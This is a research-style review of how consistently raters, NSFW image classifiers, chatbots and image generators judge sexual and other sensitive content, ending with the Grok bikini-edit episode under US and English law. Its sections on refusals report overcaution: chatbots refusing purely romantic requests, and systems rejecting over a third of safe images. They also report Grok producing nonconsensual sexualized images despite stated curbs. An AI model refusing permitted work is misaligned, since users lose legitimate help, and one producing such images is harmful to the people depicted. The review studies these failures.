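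More ratings also cost more. DIVE paid $22.50 for rating about 50 images, or 45 cents a rating. At that rate, 32 ratings for each of 100,000 images would cost about $1.4 million, compared with $225,000 for five. Many more people would also have to look at sexual material. DIVE's form hid each image until the rater chose to see it, but that doesn't reduce the number of viewings required.

Jury learning avoids part of this burden, since it worked with five ratings per comment. A model can also rate most items, with people rating only where it does badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does this by collecting extra human ratings from the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst. The paper notes that members of those groups then do more of the work. With sexual images, they would also see more of the material.

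### Sending disputed items to people

A developer can let the model decide the clear cases and send the unclear ones to human reviewers. With label shares, the unclear cases would be the pictures whose scores fall near the cutoff. With jury learning, they would be the pictures on which the 100 panels often reach different verdicts.

Models can find disputed items somewhat better than they can imitate the people who disagree. Saakyan and colleagues trained Gemma to distinguish texts that only one cultural group considered unsafe from texts that every group considered safe. It reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with the 0.67 a model would have scored by calling every text disputed, since half the test items were.

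Only about 11% of the texts in the full dataset were disputed in this sense. If the classifier caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged 28% of the others, which is consistent with its F1, reviewers would have to read about a third of all the texts, and roughly three in four of those wouldn't be disputed. That is about twice as efficient as picking texts at random, which may be worthwhile for a small platform but would still leave a large one with an enormous amount of reading.

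A reviewer may be able to look up missing context or correct a misreading of the rules. But if 60% of people think a pose is sexualized and 40% don't, a reviewer's personal opinion only adds one more rating. In those cases the reviewer needs a written policy to apply, or the authority to make one.

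## How consistently image classifiers flag sexual content

Image classifiers that flag sexual content are known as NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers. Early filters mostly measured how much of a picture was bare skin, a method that *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) criticizes because lighting and skin color affect the result. NVIDIA's documentation page *image.classifiers.nsfw* describes a newer design, in which CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, converts the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network uses that list to estimate the likelihood that the picture is sexually explicit.

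Many image classifiers give several scores, so someone has to decide how to combine them. For example, a swimwear photo might score 0.40 for "neutral", 0.35 for "sexy", 0.20 for "porn" and 0.05 for "hentai" (drawn pornography).

| How the software uses the scores | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Takes the category with the highest score | Passed as neutral |
| Adds the three sexual scores and flags a total above 0.5 | Flagged, at 0.60 |
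| Flags the photo if any one sexual score is above 0.5 | Passed |
| Flags the photo if any one sexual score is above 0.3 | Flagged |

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the first method, with slightly different categories. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) added the three sexual scores together. The bikini pictures in ImageNet, a large research collection, had an average total of 0.859, so a filter that blocked totals above 0.5 would block many swimwear ads. The forum software Discourse lets each forum's operator set a separate threshold for each category.

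ShieldGemma 2, a classifier that Google released in 2025, gets its score differently. It is a language model that can process images, and it receives a picture with a written rule and the question of whether the picture breaks the rule. Leaving out two adjustable constants, the score is

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) is the probability that the model's answer begins with "Yes". If P(Yes) is 0.6 and P(No) is 0.3, the score is 0.67, which a threshold of 0.5 would flag and one of 0.7 would pass. The score measures how strongly the model favors "Yes". It doesn't measure how explicit the picture is, or how many people would object to it.

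### Different rules under the same name

Two classifiers for "sexual content" may enforce different rules, so even with identical thresholds they could disagree about the same kind of photo every time without either making a mistake. The default rule in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) forbids "explicit or graphic sexual acts" and gives pornography and erotic nudity as examples. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier with two separate rules. One forbids sexually explicit content, and the other forbids visible genitals, which it defines to include an exposed breast or nipple. A vacation photo of a woman sunbathing topless breaks LlavaGuard's nudity rule, but it breaks ShieldGemma's rule only if the nudity counts as erotic.

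The labels can also contain unwritten rules. People labeled LlavaGuard's training images, and a language model then wrote explanations to fit their labels. A picture of a couple was labeled a violation, with the explanation that a hand on the other person's buttocks is "suggestive", although the written rule forbids only explicit content. A picture of shirtless people playing chess in a pool was labeled acceptable. The rule mentions nipples without specifying men's or women's, but the players are presumably men, so the label may reflect an unwritten exception for men. ShieldGemma's training labels came from Gemini, a larger Google model, which applied the written policy using a few examples, so any unwritten rules in those labels would come from Gemini.

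Google's own test suggests that the number of images a classifier flags depends partly on the rules it is given. The test used about 500 generated images, 39% of which broke Google's rule on sexual content. The published results imply that LlavaGuard flagged about 76% of all the images with its own instructions and 57% with Google's, while ShieldGemma flagged about 40%. Google counted LlavaGuard's extra flags as errors, but some may be correct under LlavaGuard's own rules, which also cover harms other than sex. The ShieldGemma team also relabeled part of *UnsafeBench* (2024), a public collection of about 10,000 images, to fit its policies. As a result, some images that the collection's makers had labeled unsafe for sexual content counted as safe.

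A low test score can mean that a classifier is inaccurate or that its rule differs from the test's. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with the labels two people agreed on for 400 generated images. The classifiers matched those labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. Since each image was labeled either safe or unsafe, the first and third classifiers must have disagreed with each other on at least 30% of them. But the first, Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, was designed mainly to catch sexual content, while the people labeled unsafe content of every kind.

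### Three verdicts on the same images

Rastogi and colleagues ran LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma on the 1,000 DIVE images and compared the results with the majority vote of five policy raters. The raters marked 24% of the images unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Type of image | Number | All three passed | All three flagged | Split | Share flagged by all three, of those that any flagged |
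|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 300 | 115 | 51 | 134 (45%) | 28% |
| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 | 142 (57%) | 13% |
| Biased | 450 | 307 | 16 | 127 (28%) | 11% |

The three classifiers agreed most often about the biased images, but mainly because they left most of them unflagged. ShieldGemma's default policy has no rule against bias. They agreed more about which images to flag when the images were explicit, but all three flagged only 28% of the explicit images that at least one of them flagged. These counts imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.31 and 0.40 for the explicit images.

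These figures don't show how often classifiers disagree about ordinary uploads, because the DIVE team favored disputed images. That selection also determined the policy raters' 24%. In the larger collection the images came from, most policy raters had called 53% of images unsafe. So the close match between 24% and 25% doesn't show that ShieldGemma is about as strict as the policy raters.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the policy raters and both classifiers with DIVE's ordinary raters, using the most common harm score for each image. All three missed many biased images that ordinary raters considered harmful, but relatively few explicit ones. But this comparison favors strict classifiers, because a classifier that flagged every image would not miss any harmful ones.

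Newer systems also seem to handle sexual images better than other kinds. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested whether image-editing systems would accept pictures it had labeled safe or unsafe. In the sexual category, Gemini accepted 65% of the safe pictures and 24% of the unsafe ones, and GPT accepted 60% and 15%. In the hate category, GPT accepted about two-thirds of both. The paper suggests that the systems do better on sexual images because developers have worked on NSFW classifiers for more than a decade. Still, both systems rejected more than a third of the safe pictures in the sexual category.

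LlavaGuard also does worse on ambiguous images in its developers' test. Its larger version misclassified 6% of clear images and 12% of ambiguous ones. Helff and colleagues call the gap minimal, although the error rate doubles. The 12% may be an estimate, since for all four models in the table, overall accuracy is exactly halfway between accuracy on clear images and accuracy on ambiguous ones.

### Mistakes in the labels

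Classifiers agree much more often when they are separating pornography from ordinary pictures. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools on 1,000 images from a standard pornography dataset and 1,000 neutral ones. Amazon's tool matched the labels on 94% of the images and Microsoft's on 95%, so the two must have agreed on at least 89%.

Some of the remaining errors were in the dataset's labels. The researchers' own system, VModA, classified 82 of the 8,595 images in the pornography test set as normal even though they were labeled pornographic. The researchers reviewed those 82 and judged that 62 were normal or at least shouldn't have been labeled pornographic. The images were frames from pornographic videos and were labeled according to the video, even if the frame itself showed nothing explicit. A frame's label could therefore be wrong even if everyone agreed on what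 pornography is.

There were mistakes in the other direction too. VModA had flagged 16 supposedly neutral images, and the reviewers found that six were implicitly pornographic. (The paper calls these 16 images "positive", a word it seems to use for harmless pictures.)

The 62 mislabeled images are less than 1% of the test set but account for three-quarters of the system's apparent misses. More images could be mislabeled, because the researchers checked only those on which their system and the label disagreed. They did not recheck any harmless frames that both called pornographic. The reviewers were also three of the paper's authors, who had some interest in finding that their system was right. They did the review themselves so that nobody else would have to look at the material.

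Classifiers also make plain errors about what is in a picture. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on pictures chosen because the nudity was obvious. The detector missed 21% and 25% of the exposed body parts in two collections, and 12% in a third collection of generated images. Whether a body part is exposed is a factual question, so these are errors under any moral standard. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes some other mismatches between detectors and people to differences in strictness, and recommends boundaries that users can adjust.

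### Whose pictures get flagged

In 2023, the Guardian published tests by the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann, who found that commercial tools tended to rate photos of women as more "racy" than comparable photos of men. The companies may have changed those tools since. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three widely used classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* reports that three classifiers treated artistic nudes differently depending on the subject's gender and the style of the work.

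More recent studies mostly use NSFW classifiers to measure something other than the classifiers' consistency. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran one on generated images to compare how often it flagged images of people of different genders and races. A higher rate for women could mean that the image generator sexualizes women, that the classifier flags comparable images of women more readily, or both.

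Abdel Magid and colleagues faced the same problem but partly got around it by also measuring bare skin. They used reward models, which score the quality of generated images, to steer an image generator toward higher-scoring pictures. With one reward model, PickScore, the share of pictures that an NSFW classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. A classifier that was quicker to flag women could have produced part of that gap. But the share of each person's visible area that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women, so classifier skew is unlikely to be the whole explanation. There seems to be no recent public audit comparing how NSFW classifiers perform across body types or cultures.

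For *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, Griffin (2024) interviewed 12 queer Instagram users in Berlin about their experiences of moderation, which statistics like these don't capture. They felt that the platform's rules favored the perspective of straight men and limited how they could express themselves. The removal of friends' posts affected them too, because it changed what their community could share. They didn't think better explanations and appeals would be enough. Griffin recruited them through acquaintances, and they were mostly young, white and heavy users of Instagram, so the interviews can't show how often the platform makes mistakes or whether it removes queer users' posts more often than other people's.

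Griffin also separates two complaints. One is that moderators and software enforce a rule more strictly against some groups. The other is that the rule itself disadvantages a group, even when everyone applies it consistently. For example, Instagram's ban on nudity covers some photos of "female nipples", with exceptions such as breastfeeding and protest, so even perfectly consistent enforcement would treat men and women differently.

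### Telling skew from noise

An erratic classifier changes its verdict for no good reason, while a skewed one can be perfectly repeatable and still treat one group more strictly. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) offers a way to tell them apart, although it was developed for fake-news detectors. It changes only the stated gender of a speaker and counts how often the verdict flips, and in which direction. An auditor could do the same with pairs of photos that differ only in whether they show a man or a woman. Here are invented results for 1,000 such pairs:

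| | Only the woman flagged | Only the man flagged | Pairs with different verdicts | Gap in flagging rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95 | 5 | 10% | 9 points |
| Classifier B | 52 | 48 | 10% | 0.4 points |

The two classifiers flip equally often, but A is skewed and B is probably erratic. To confirm this, the auditor could crop each photo slightly or save it again at a lower quality. A's verdicts should mostly stay the same, and B's should often change. Submitting the same file twice isn't enough for most classifiers, because they will return the same score. Resubmitting is worth trying with LlavaGuard, because it writes out its answer and the DIVE team ran it with a little randomness.

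Another test, equalized odds, checks whether the classifier wrongly flags acceptable photos of women and men at the same rate, and whether it catches the same share of prohibited photos of each. The test measures errors against raters' labels, which may have the same skew as the classifier. If raters were stricter with photos of women, a classifier that reproduced their labels exactly would pass with no errors for either group.

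Matched pairs avoid that problem because they don't need labels, but someone has to decide which photos match. Many of Griffin's interviewees would presumably count a topless woman and a topless man on the same beach as a match, but Instagram's rule treats them differently. If the auditor includes such pairs, a classifier that enforces the rule perfectly will look skewed, and retraining it to follow the rule more closely won't reduce the skew.

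## How consistently chatbots and image generators refuse

Unlike most image classifiers, chatbots and image generators produce each answer partly at random, so they can refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. Researchers use four tests to measure how much refusals vary.

| Test | What changes | What a different answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same request repeated | Nothing | Chance, or the company has updated the system |
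| The same request reworded | The phrasing | The model reacts to wording, unless the new wording asks for something else |
| The same request about another group | The gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation of the person depicted | Unequal treatment, unless the company's rules make that distinction |
| The same request to another model | The model | The companies have different rules, or one model doesn't follow its own |

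Few of these studies use sexual requests, so much of the evidence comes from other sensitive subjects.

### Repeating a request

Suppose a model refuses a particular request with probability *r*. Two runs differ if the model refuses the first time and complies the second, or the other way round. Each of these has probability *r*(1 − *r*), so the chance that two runs differ is

2*r*(1 − *r*)

If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, two people who send that request will get different outcomes, one a refusal and the other not, 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The chance of seeing both outcomes rises with more runs.

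| Chance of refusal on each run | Two runs differ | Five runs include at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% |
| 30% | 42% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |

A study that sends each request five times will report much more inconsistency than one that sends it twice, even if both test the same model.

*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes an artist who tried 24 times to get pictures of "intimacy" from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Its moderation system blocked five attempts. At that rate, if the artist tried twice, one attempt would be blocked and the other allowed about a third of the time. With only 24 attempts, though, the true block rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

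The formula applies to a single request, and using it on an average refusal rate over many requests can be misleading. A model that refuses 30% of a test set may refuse the same 30% every time, in which case no two runs differ. *DeflectBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it sent models 1,200 requests for misleading arguments, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 48.4% of the requests all five times, never refused 44.1%, and gave mixed answers to only 7.5%. Two runs would differ on about 3% of requests. If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to refuse every request, about 94% of them would have had mixed answers.

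Smaller models seem to be less stable. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, and had an AI judge mark each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict. The rate depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Over five runs at the highest temperature tested, 13% to 24% of requests got more than one verdict. At zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to mistakes by the judge.

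The unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same verdict. By this measure, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen argues that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all. A request for a suggestive love scene may be unclear in the same way, but that would need a separate test.

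Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds another source of variation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) had four such models reason about the same request several times. Their decisions to refuse or comply varied much less when the researchers fixed the reasoning and let only the final answer vary, so part of the decision depends on the reasoning the model happens to produce.

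### Romantic and sexual requests to four chatbots

For *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) sent 20 role-play requests to four chatbots in April and May 2025, with five requests at each of four levels of explicitness. The lowest level was romantic, such as watching a sunset together, and the highest asked for graphic descriptions of sex. Lai scored each answer from 0, a complete refusal, to 4, a description of sexual activity.

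| Chatbot | What it did as the requests became more explicit |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused all 20, including the purely romantic ones |
| GPT-4o | Joined in with romance, then politely declined and offered something milder |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted the two lower levels, gave mixed answers at the third and refused everything at the fourth |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Alternated between sexual replies and refusals within the third level |

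For one mildly suggestive request, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4. Lai calls such differences arbitrary for users, since the answer depends on which product they happen to use. But the patterns for Claude and GPT-4o suggest that their companies apply different policies. Claude was the strictest and most predictable of the four.

DeepSeek's pattern looks more like a failure to apply any one policy, but the evidence is inconsistent. Lai cites the answer to request 11 as an example of sexual engagement, yet gives it a score of 1, which means a polite refusal. The paper presents the answer to request 13 as a flat refusal, but later quotes a different answer that begins a sensual scene after an assurance that it will stay respectful. The request numbers may be misprints, or DeepSeek may have answered more than once.

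Answers like that last one also make refusals hard to count. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of needless refusals, counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That method is quick, but it would miss GPT-4o's refusal, "Let's keep things respectful for everyone". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead judge whether the reply delivers what the user asked for, regardless of its wording.

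Lai acknowledges that the set of requests is small. A chatbot that refused only 80% of the most explicit requests would still refuse five out of five about a third of the time, so Gemini's cutoff at the fourth level could be less consistent than it looks. The paper also gives only one score per request, so it can't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer again. All four companies have since replaced these models. No published test seems to repeat romantic or sexual requests on models released since mid-2026.

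### Warnings instead of refusals

Chatbots hardly ever refuse to discuss books with sexual themes. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six models on 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict, and on 200 similar books with no such record. Each model got 17 questions about each book. Of the 40,800 responses, 30 (0.07%) were refusals, and 27 of those were about the challenged books.

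Warnings were much more common. The researchers used software to count the answers that contained phrases such as "mature content" or "explicit".

| Model | Answers with a warning, challenged books | Answers with a warning, other books |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 30% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 33% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 52% | 39% |

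Sexual themes probably explain part of the gap. Sexual content came up in 87.5% of the models' answers about the challenged books and 44.5% of those about the others. But the challenged books also deal more often with race and with gay and transgender characters. Yu and colleagues compare the two lists as wholes and describe their analysis as correlational.

They also conclude that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex, which their figures don't really support. They estimate that about 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others contain sexual content, a difference of 60 percentage points, but models mentioned it only 43 points more often for the challenged books. The models brought up sex too often for both lists, perhaps sometimes just to say that a book had none.

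The warning gap depended heavily on the question. It was largest, at 19 points, when models were asked why people had challenged the book. An accurate answer to that question often needs a word like "explicit", which the software counts as a warning, so part of the gap may only reflect accurate answers. When asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes, the models were cautious about every book and the gap disappeared. Because these questions ask for different things, they don't cleanly test the effect of rewording. A clean test would need several versions of one question that people agree mean the same thing.

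### Changing only the person depicted

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models protect some groups more than others. They wrote 800 requests for hostile text, left a blank for the target, and filled it with each of 41 groups. They sent these prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the models refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, and more often for Jews and Muslims than for Taoists. They also refused more requests about Mexicans than about Americans, Canadians or the French. GPT-4o, however, showed no significant difference by gender.

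Under a rule against hostile text about any group, the model should refuse all of these requests, so its lower refusal rates for men and Taoists are failures. Some people may still think the difference is reasonable, because the extra refusals protect groups that attract a lot of abuse.

Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, applied a similar test to pictures. They took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked two image models to make each person look, for example, "Hispanic and gay" or "White and straight". They used eight such combinations for each face and sent identical requests five times to see whether the answers changed. None of the requests was for sexual content.

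OpenAI's model, gpt-image-1-mini, refused 17%, 24% or 30% of identically worded requests, depending on which of three collections the faces came from. It refused requests involving "gay" more often than those involving "straight", and requests involving Asian and Hispanic more often than those involving Black or White. It also sometimes refused a request on one run and accepted it on another. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, refused only 5 of 8,016 requests, and its answers hardly changed between runs.

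Datta and colleagues describe Gemini's refusals as more deterministic. But a model that almost never refuses will look consistent even if its refusals are random. If it randomly refuses one request in a thousand, two runs will differ only about 0.2% of the time. A fair comparison of stability would use requests that both models refuse at similar rates.

The figures for OpenAI's model probably understate how often it refused a single attempt, because they appear to count only requests that still had no picture after five tries, about 24% overall. If every request had the same chance of refusal, that chance would have to be about 75% per try to leave 24% without a picture. The true rate per try is presumably lower, because the model seems to have refused some requests every time and others never.

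The same team also asked for faces "with a criminal record" or without one. In the first version, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of requests to make a person look Black and with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% for Black and without one. Both requests specified a Black person, so the 62-point difference reflects the criminal record and doesn't measure racial bias, although it was smaller for the other three ethnic groups. When the researchers revised the wording for unrelated reasons, both companies' models accepted more than 97% of the requests. A developer who tested only one of the two wordings would have been misled about how the model handles such requests.

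*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) examined whether models' refusals of requests that sexualize girls vary with the girl's race. Adultification bias is the tendency to treat Black girls as older and less innocent than White girls of the same age. Of the four image generators tested, only Meta's refused any of the requests. It refused less often when the request specified a Black girl than a White or Asian one, but the differences were not statistically significant.

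The researchers sent each request as few as 15 times, so they could have missed a large gap. With 15 attempts per group, even ten refusals for one group and five for the other would not be a statistically significant difference (p = 0.14). Their result is weak evidence of a racial gap in refusals, but it isn't evidence that refusal rates are equal. The products differed more clearly. Three generators refused nothing, while Google's Imagen models refused so many requests for pictures of minors that Castleman and Korolova couldn't include those models.

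Refusal rates can also differ by ethnic group when models answer questions about people in existing pictures. In *VISTA* (2026), four of six vision models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any ethnic group. The other two refused most often for pictures of Asian people. Qwen2-VL's rate ranged from 35% for Black people to 51% for Asian people, and Phi-3.5-Vision's from 49% for Middle Eastern people to 65% for Asian people.

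### Different policies or one policy applied unevenly?

A chatbot is inconsistent if it gives different answers to requests that its own policy treats alike. Chatbots from two companies can disagree about romantic role-play without either making a mistake, because they can follow different rules, as classifiers can.

A single answer from each model can't separate the two. If two models refuse a request with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that their answers differ is

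*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

If two models each have a 0.3 probability of refusing a request, and each is asked once, they will give different answers 42% of the time, even though they behave identically. Researchers therefore need to repeat each request several times on each model. If one model nearly always refuses and the other nearly always complies, as Claude and DeepSeek may have done on the mildly suggestive request, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

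In *DeflectBench*, more recent models also differed clearly in how consistently they refused. All five times they were asked, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 40% of the requests for misleading arguments and GPT-5.5 refused 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 never refused the same request more than once in five tries.

A company may be stricter than its competitor on one subject and more lenient on another. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. Datta and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the companies' earlier models. The two studies used different requests, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that either company changed its rules. Some of the Google model's refusals are hard to explain by any sensible rule. For example, it refused all three times it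 was given a neutral request about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people.

Showing that a model has failed to follow its own policy requires knowing the policy, which refusals seldom explain. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which fully or partly complied with between 8% and 38% of them. Of the refusals, 70% cited ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason and only 6% mentioned the company's rules. Companies publish some of their rules, but those rules can conflict with one another.

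A model's stated reasons for refusing can also be used to check its consistency. Some of the refusals that Datta and colleagues collected include the explanation that changing a person's apparent ethnicity or sexual orientation could reinforce stereotypes. That reason applies equally to the thousands of such requests that the models accepted. Both models also refused more than 90% of the time to say which of two people was more likely to be gay, but they often complied with requests to make someone look gay. A company could defend treating these requests differently, but not by saying that sexual orientation has no visible signs.

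Outsiders have a clearer standard for judging refusals when a company has made public promises. In January 2026, X announced limits on sexualized images from its chatbot Grok. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then asked Grok for sexualized pictures of people who had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

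The difference between Grok and the other chatbots is far too large to be chance. Grok's fall from 82% to 67% between the two rounds could be, since a change that large would turn up about one time in ten even if nothing about Grok had changed. X and its sister company xAI didn't say whether they had altered Grok between the rounds.

It is less clear whether Grok broke X's stated rule. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes how a reporter from The Verge got Grok to put him in "a variety of bikinis". X had said that it would stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people in this way. The reporter used the Grok app, the website and the private chat on X, which the phrase "the Grok account" may not cover. He also tested only pictures of himself, so this doesn't show whether Grok would have refused the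 same requests about a woman.

### Could disputed labels cause the inconsistency?

Disagreement among raters could plausibly make a chatbot inconsistent. Suppose 60% of people think a chatbot should refuse requests for mildly suggestive stories. Majority votes from panels of five would then mark about 68% of these requests for refusal, as with the pictures that 60% of people would call sexualized. A chatbot trained to imitate those labels would probably refuse new requests of this kind about 68% of the time.

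With a fixed cutoff, a classifier would give the same verdict every time at that 68%. A chatbot without a cutoff would refuse on some runs and write the story on others, and two runs would differ about 43% of the time. The labels can also lead a chatbot to treat groups differently. If raters chose refusal more often for stories about gay couples than for matching stories about straight couples, the chatbot would learn that difference even if the company's policy is the same for both.

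This outcome isn't inevitable. After a model has learned to imitate examples, developers usually train it further by rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer. This can push the model toward the answer that earns more reward until it gives that answer almost every time. GPT-5.5's all-or-nothing refusals fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

None of these studies shows that disputed labels cause inconsistent refusals. The researchers could see the models' answers but not the labels used in training. Larsen's finding that models are inconsistent on ambiguous subjects is what we would expect if disputed labels were the cause, but the training data may also have included few examples about copyright, or those answers may have been hard for the AI judge to classify. Khorramrouz and Levy cite earlier work showing that safety training data can be biased, but they didn't trace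 the gaps they found to any particular data.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether disputed labels make refusals less consistent. Researchers could train two copies of a small open model on the same requests, using majority labels from raters who disagreed for one copy and labels from a single person applying a written rule for the other. They could then send both copies the same new requests, 20 times each. If the first copy changed its answers more often than the second, or treated matched groups less equally, disputed labels would be the likely cause.

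## Whether a precise written definition removes the disagreement

Detailed rules can make raters much more consistent, as Röttger and colleagues' guidelines on hate speech did. Someone who wants consistent verdicts on sexual images might therefore replace evaluative words like "indecent" with a list of the body parts, clothing and acts that count. Raters who disagree about whether a picture is indecent will usually agree about whether it shows a bare nipple.

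American and English law both use such lists for intimate images shared without consent. A hard case for both lists arose around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to make images of real people in bikinis.

### Two lists and one altered photo

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers a "digital forgery", which the official text, GovInfo's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), defines as a computer-made or altered intimate image that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. The Act's list of body parts comes from an older law on private lawsuits, which CustomsMobile's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* reproduces. In England, it is an offence to share an image of someone in an "intimate state" without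 consent, and section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* lists what counts as an intimate state.

| | American list | English list |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple" | All or part of the "exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts" |
| Underwear | Not enough by itself | Counts as exposure |
| Sexual activity | Sexually explicit conduct, or sexual fluids | Anything "a reasonable person would consider to be sexual" |
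| Exception for ordinary sights | None in the list | Things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding |

Suppose someone uses software to replace an adult's clothes in a photo with a bikini, without that person's consent. The picture isn't intimate under the American list, because a bikini covers every body part listed. The lack of consent makes no difference, since consent matters only if a picture is intimate.

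The answer under English law is less clear. Most bikinis leave part of the breasts or buttocks bare, which is enough for an intimate state. But people ordinarily wear bikinis in public, at least on beaches, so the exception for what is ordinarily seen in public probably applies. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended a narrower exception in *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*. It would have covered only what people ordinarily see "on a public street", where bikinis are rarer, but Parliament chose the broader phrase "in public". If the edited photo is set in an office, a prosecutor could still argue that people don't ordinarily see bikinis there.

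If the software draws underwear that covers exactly as much as swimwear would, the picture almost certainly meets the definition. Whether the person who shares it has committed a crime may therefore depend on whether a garment the software invented is underwear or swimwear.

A court may have to interpret even a plain anatomical word. In the National Archives' *Bassett, R. v*, a man was charged with voyeurism after spying on another man who was wearing swimming trunks. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a bare male chest counted as exposed "breasts", and held in 2008 that it did not, according to the LCCSA's case summary (2008). That ruling settled the point for later cases, which a jury's verdict on "indecent" cannot do. The English list also includes an evaluative test, because it refers to what a reasonable person would consider sexual. If the edit adds a suggestive pose, a jury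 has to decide much the same question as raters who judge whether a picture is "sexualized".

### What users asked for

Users could reply to someone's photo on X and tell Grok how to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The barrister Mariya Peykova quotes requests to put a woman in a bikini and to replace another's outfit with dental floss (*Grok around and find out*, 2026). Axios found Grok putting women, men and objects into bikinis (*Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags*).

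Several outside groups tried to measure how much of this was happening, but they counted different things. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. That figure depends on the researcher's judgment that the person in the photo hadn't agreed. The nonprofit AI Forensics looked at 20,000 finished images and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. This count requires no judgment about consent, but it could include people who had edited pictures of themselves.

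The largest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Gadget Review's *UK Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Grok Deepfake Bikini Images* reports that the group estimated roughly 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. An estimate like this depends heavily on whether every bikini counts as sexualized, so it can't be compared directly with counts of nonconsensual requests or illegal images.

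### Why lawyers disagreed

Peykova read the English offence as covering edits that put a woman in underwear or dental floss, and thought it irrelevant that the victim had posted the original photo herself. The law firm Mills & Reeve concluded more cautiously, in *What does the law have to say about Grok* (2026), that "many" of the images would fall within the definition. According to The Spectator Australia, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that sharing pictures of people "in their underwear" without consent was a crime. None of these statements settles whether the offence covers an edit that puts a woman in a plain bikini.

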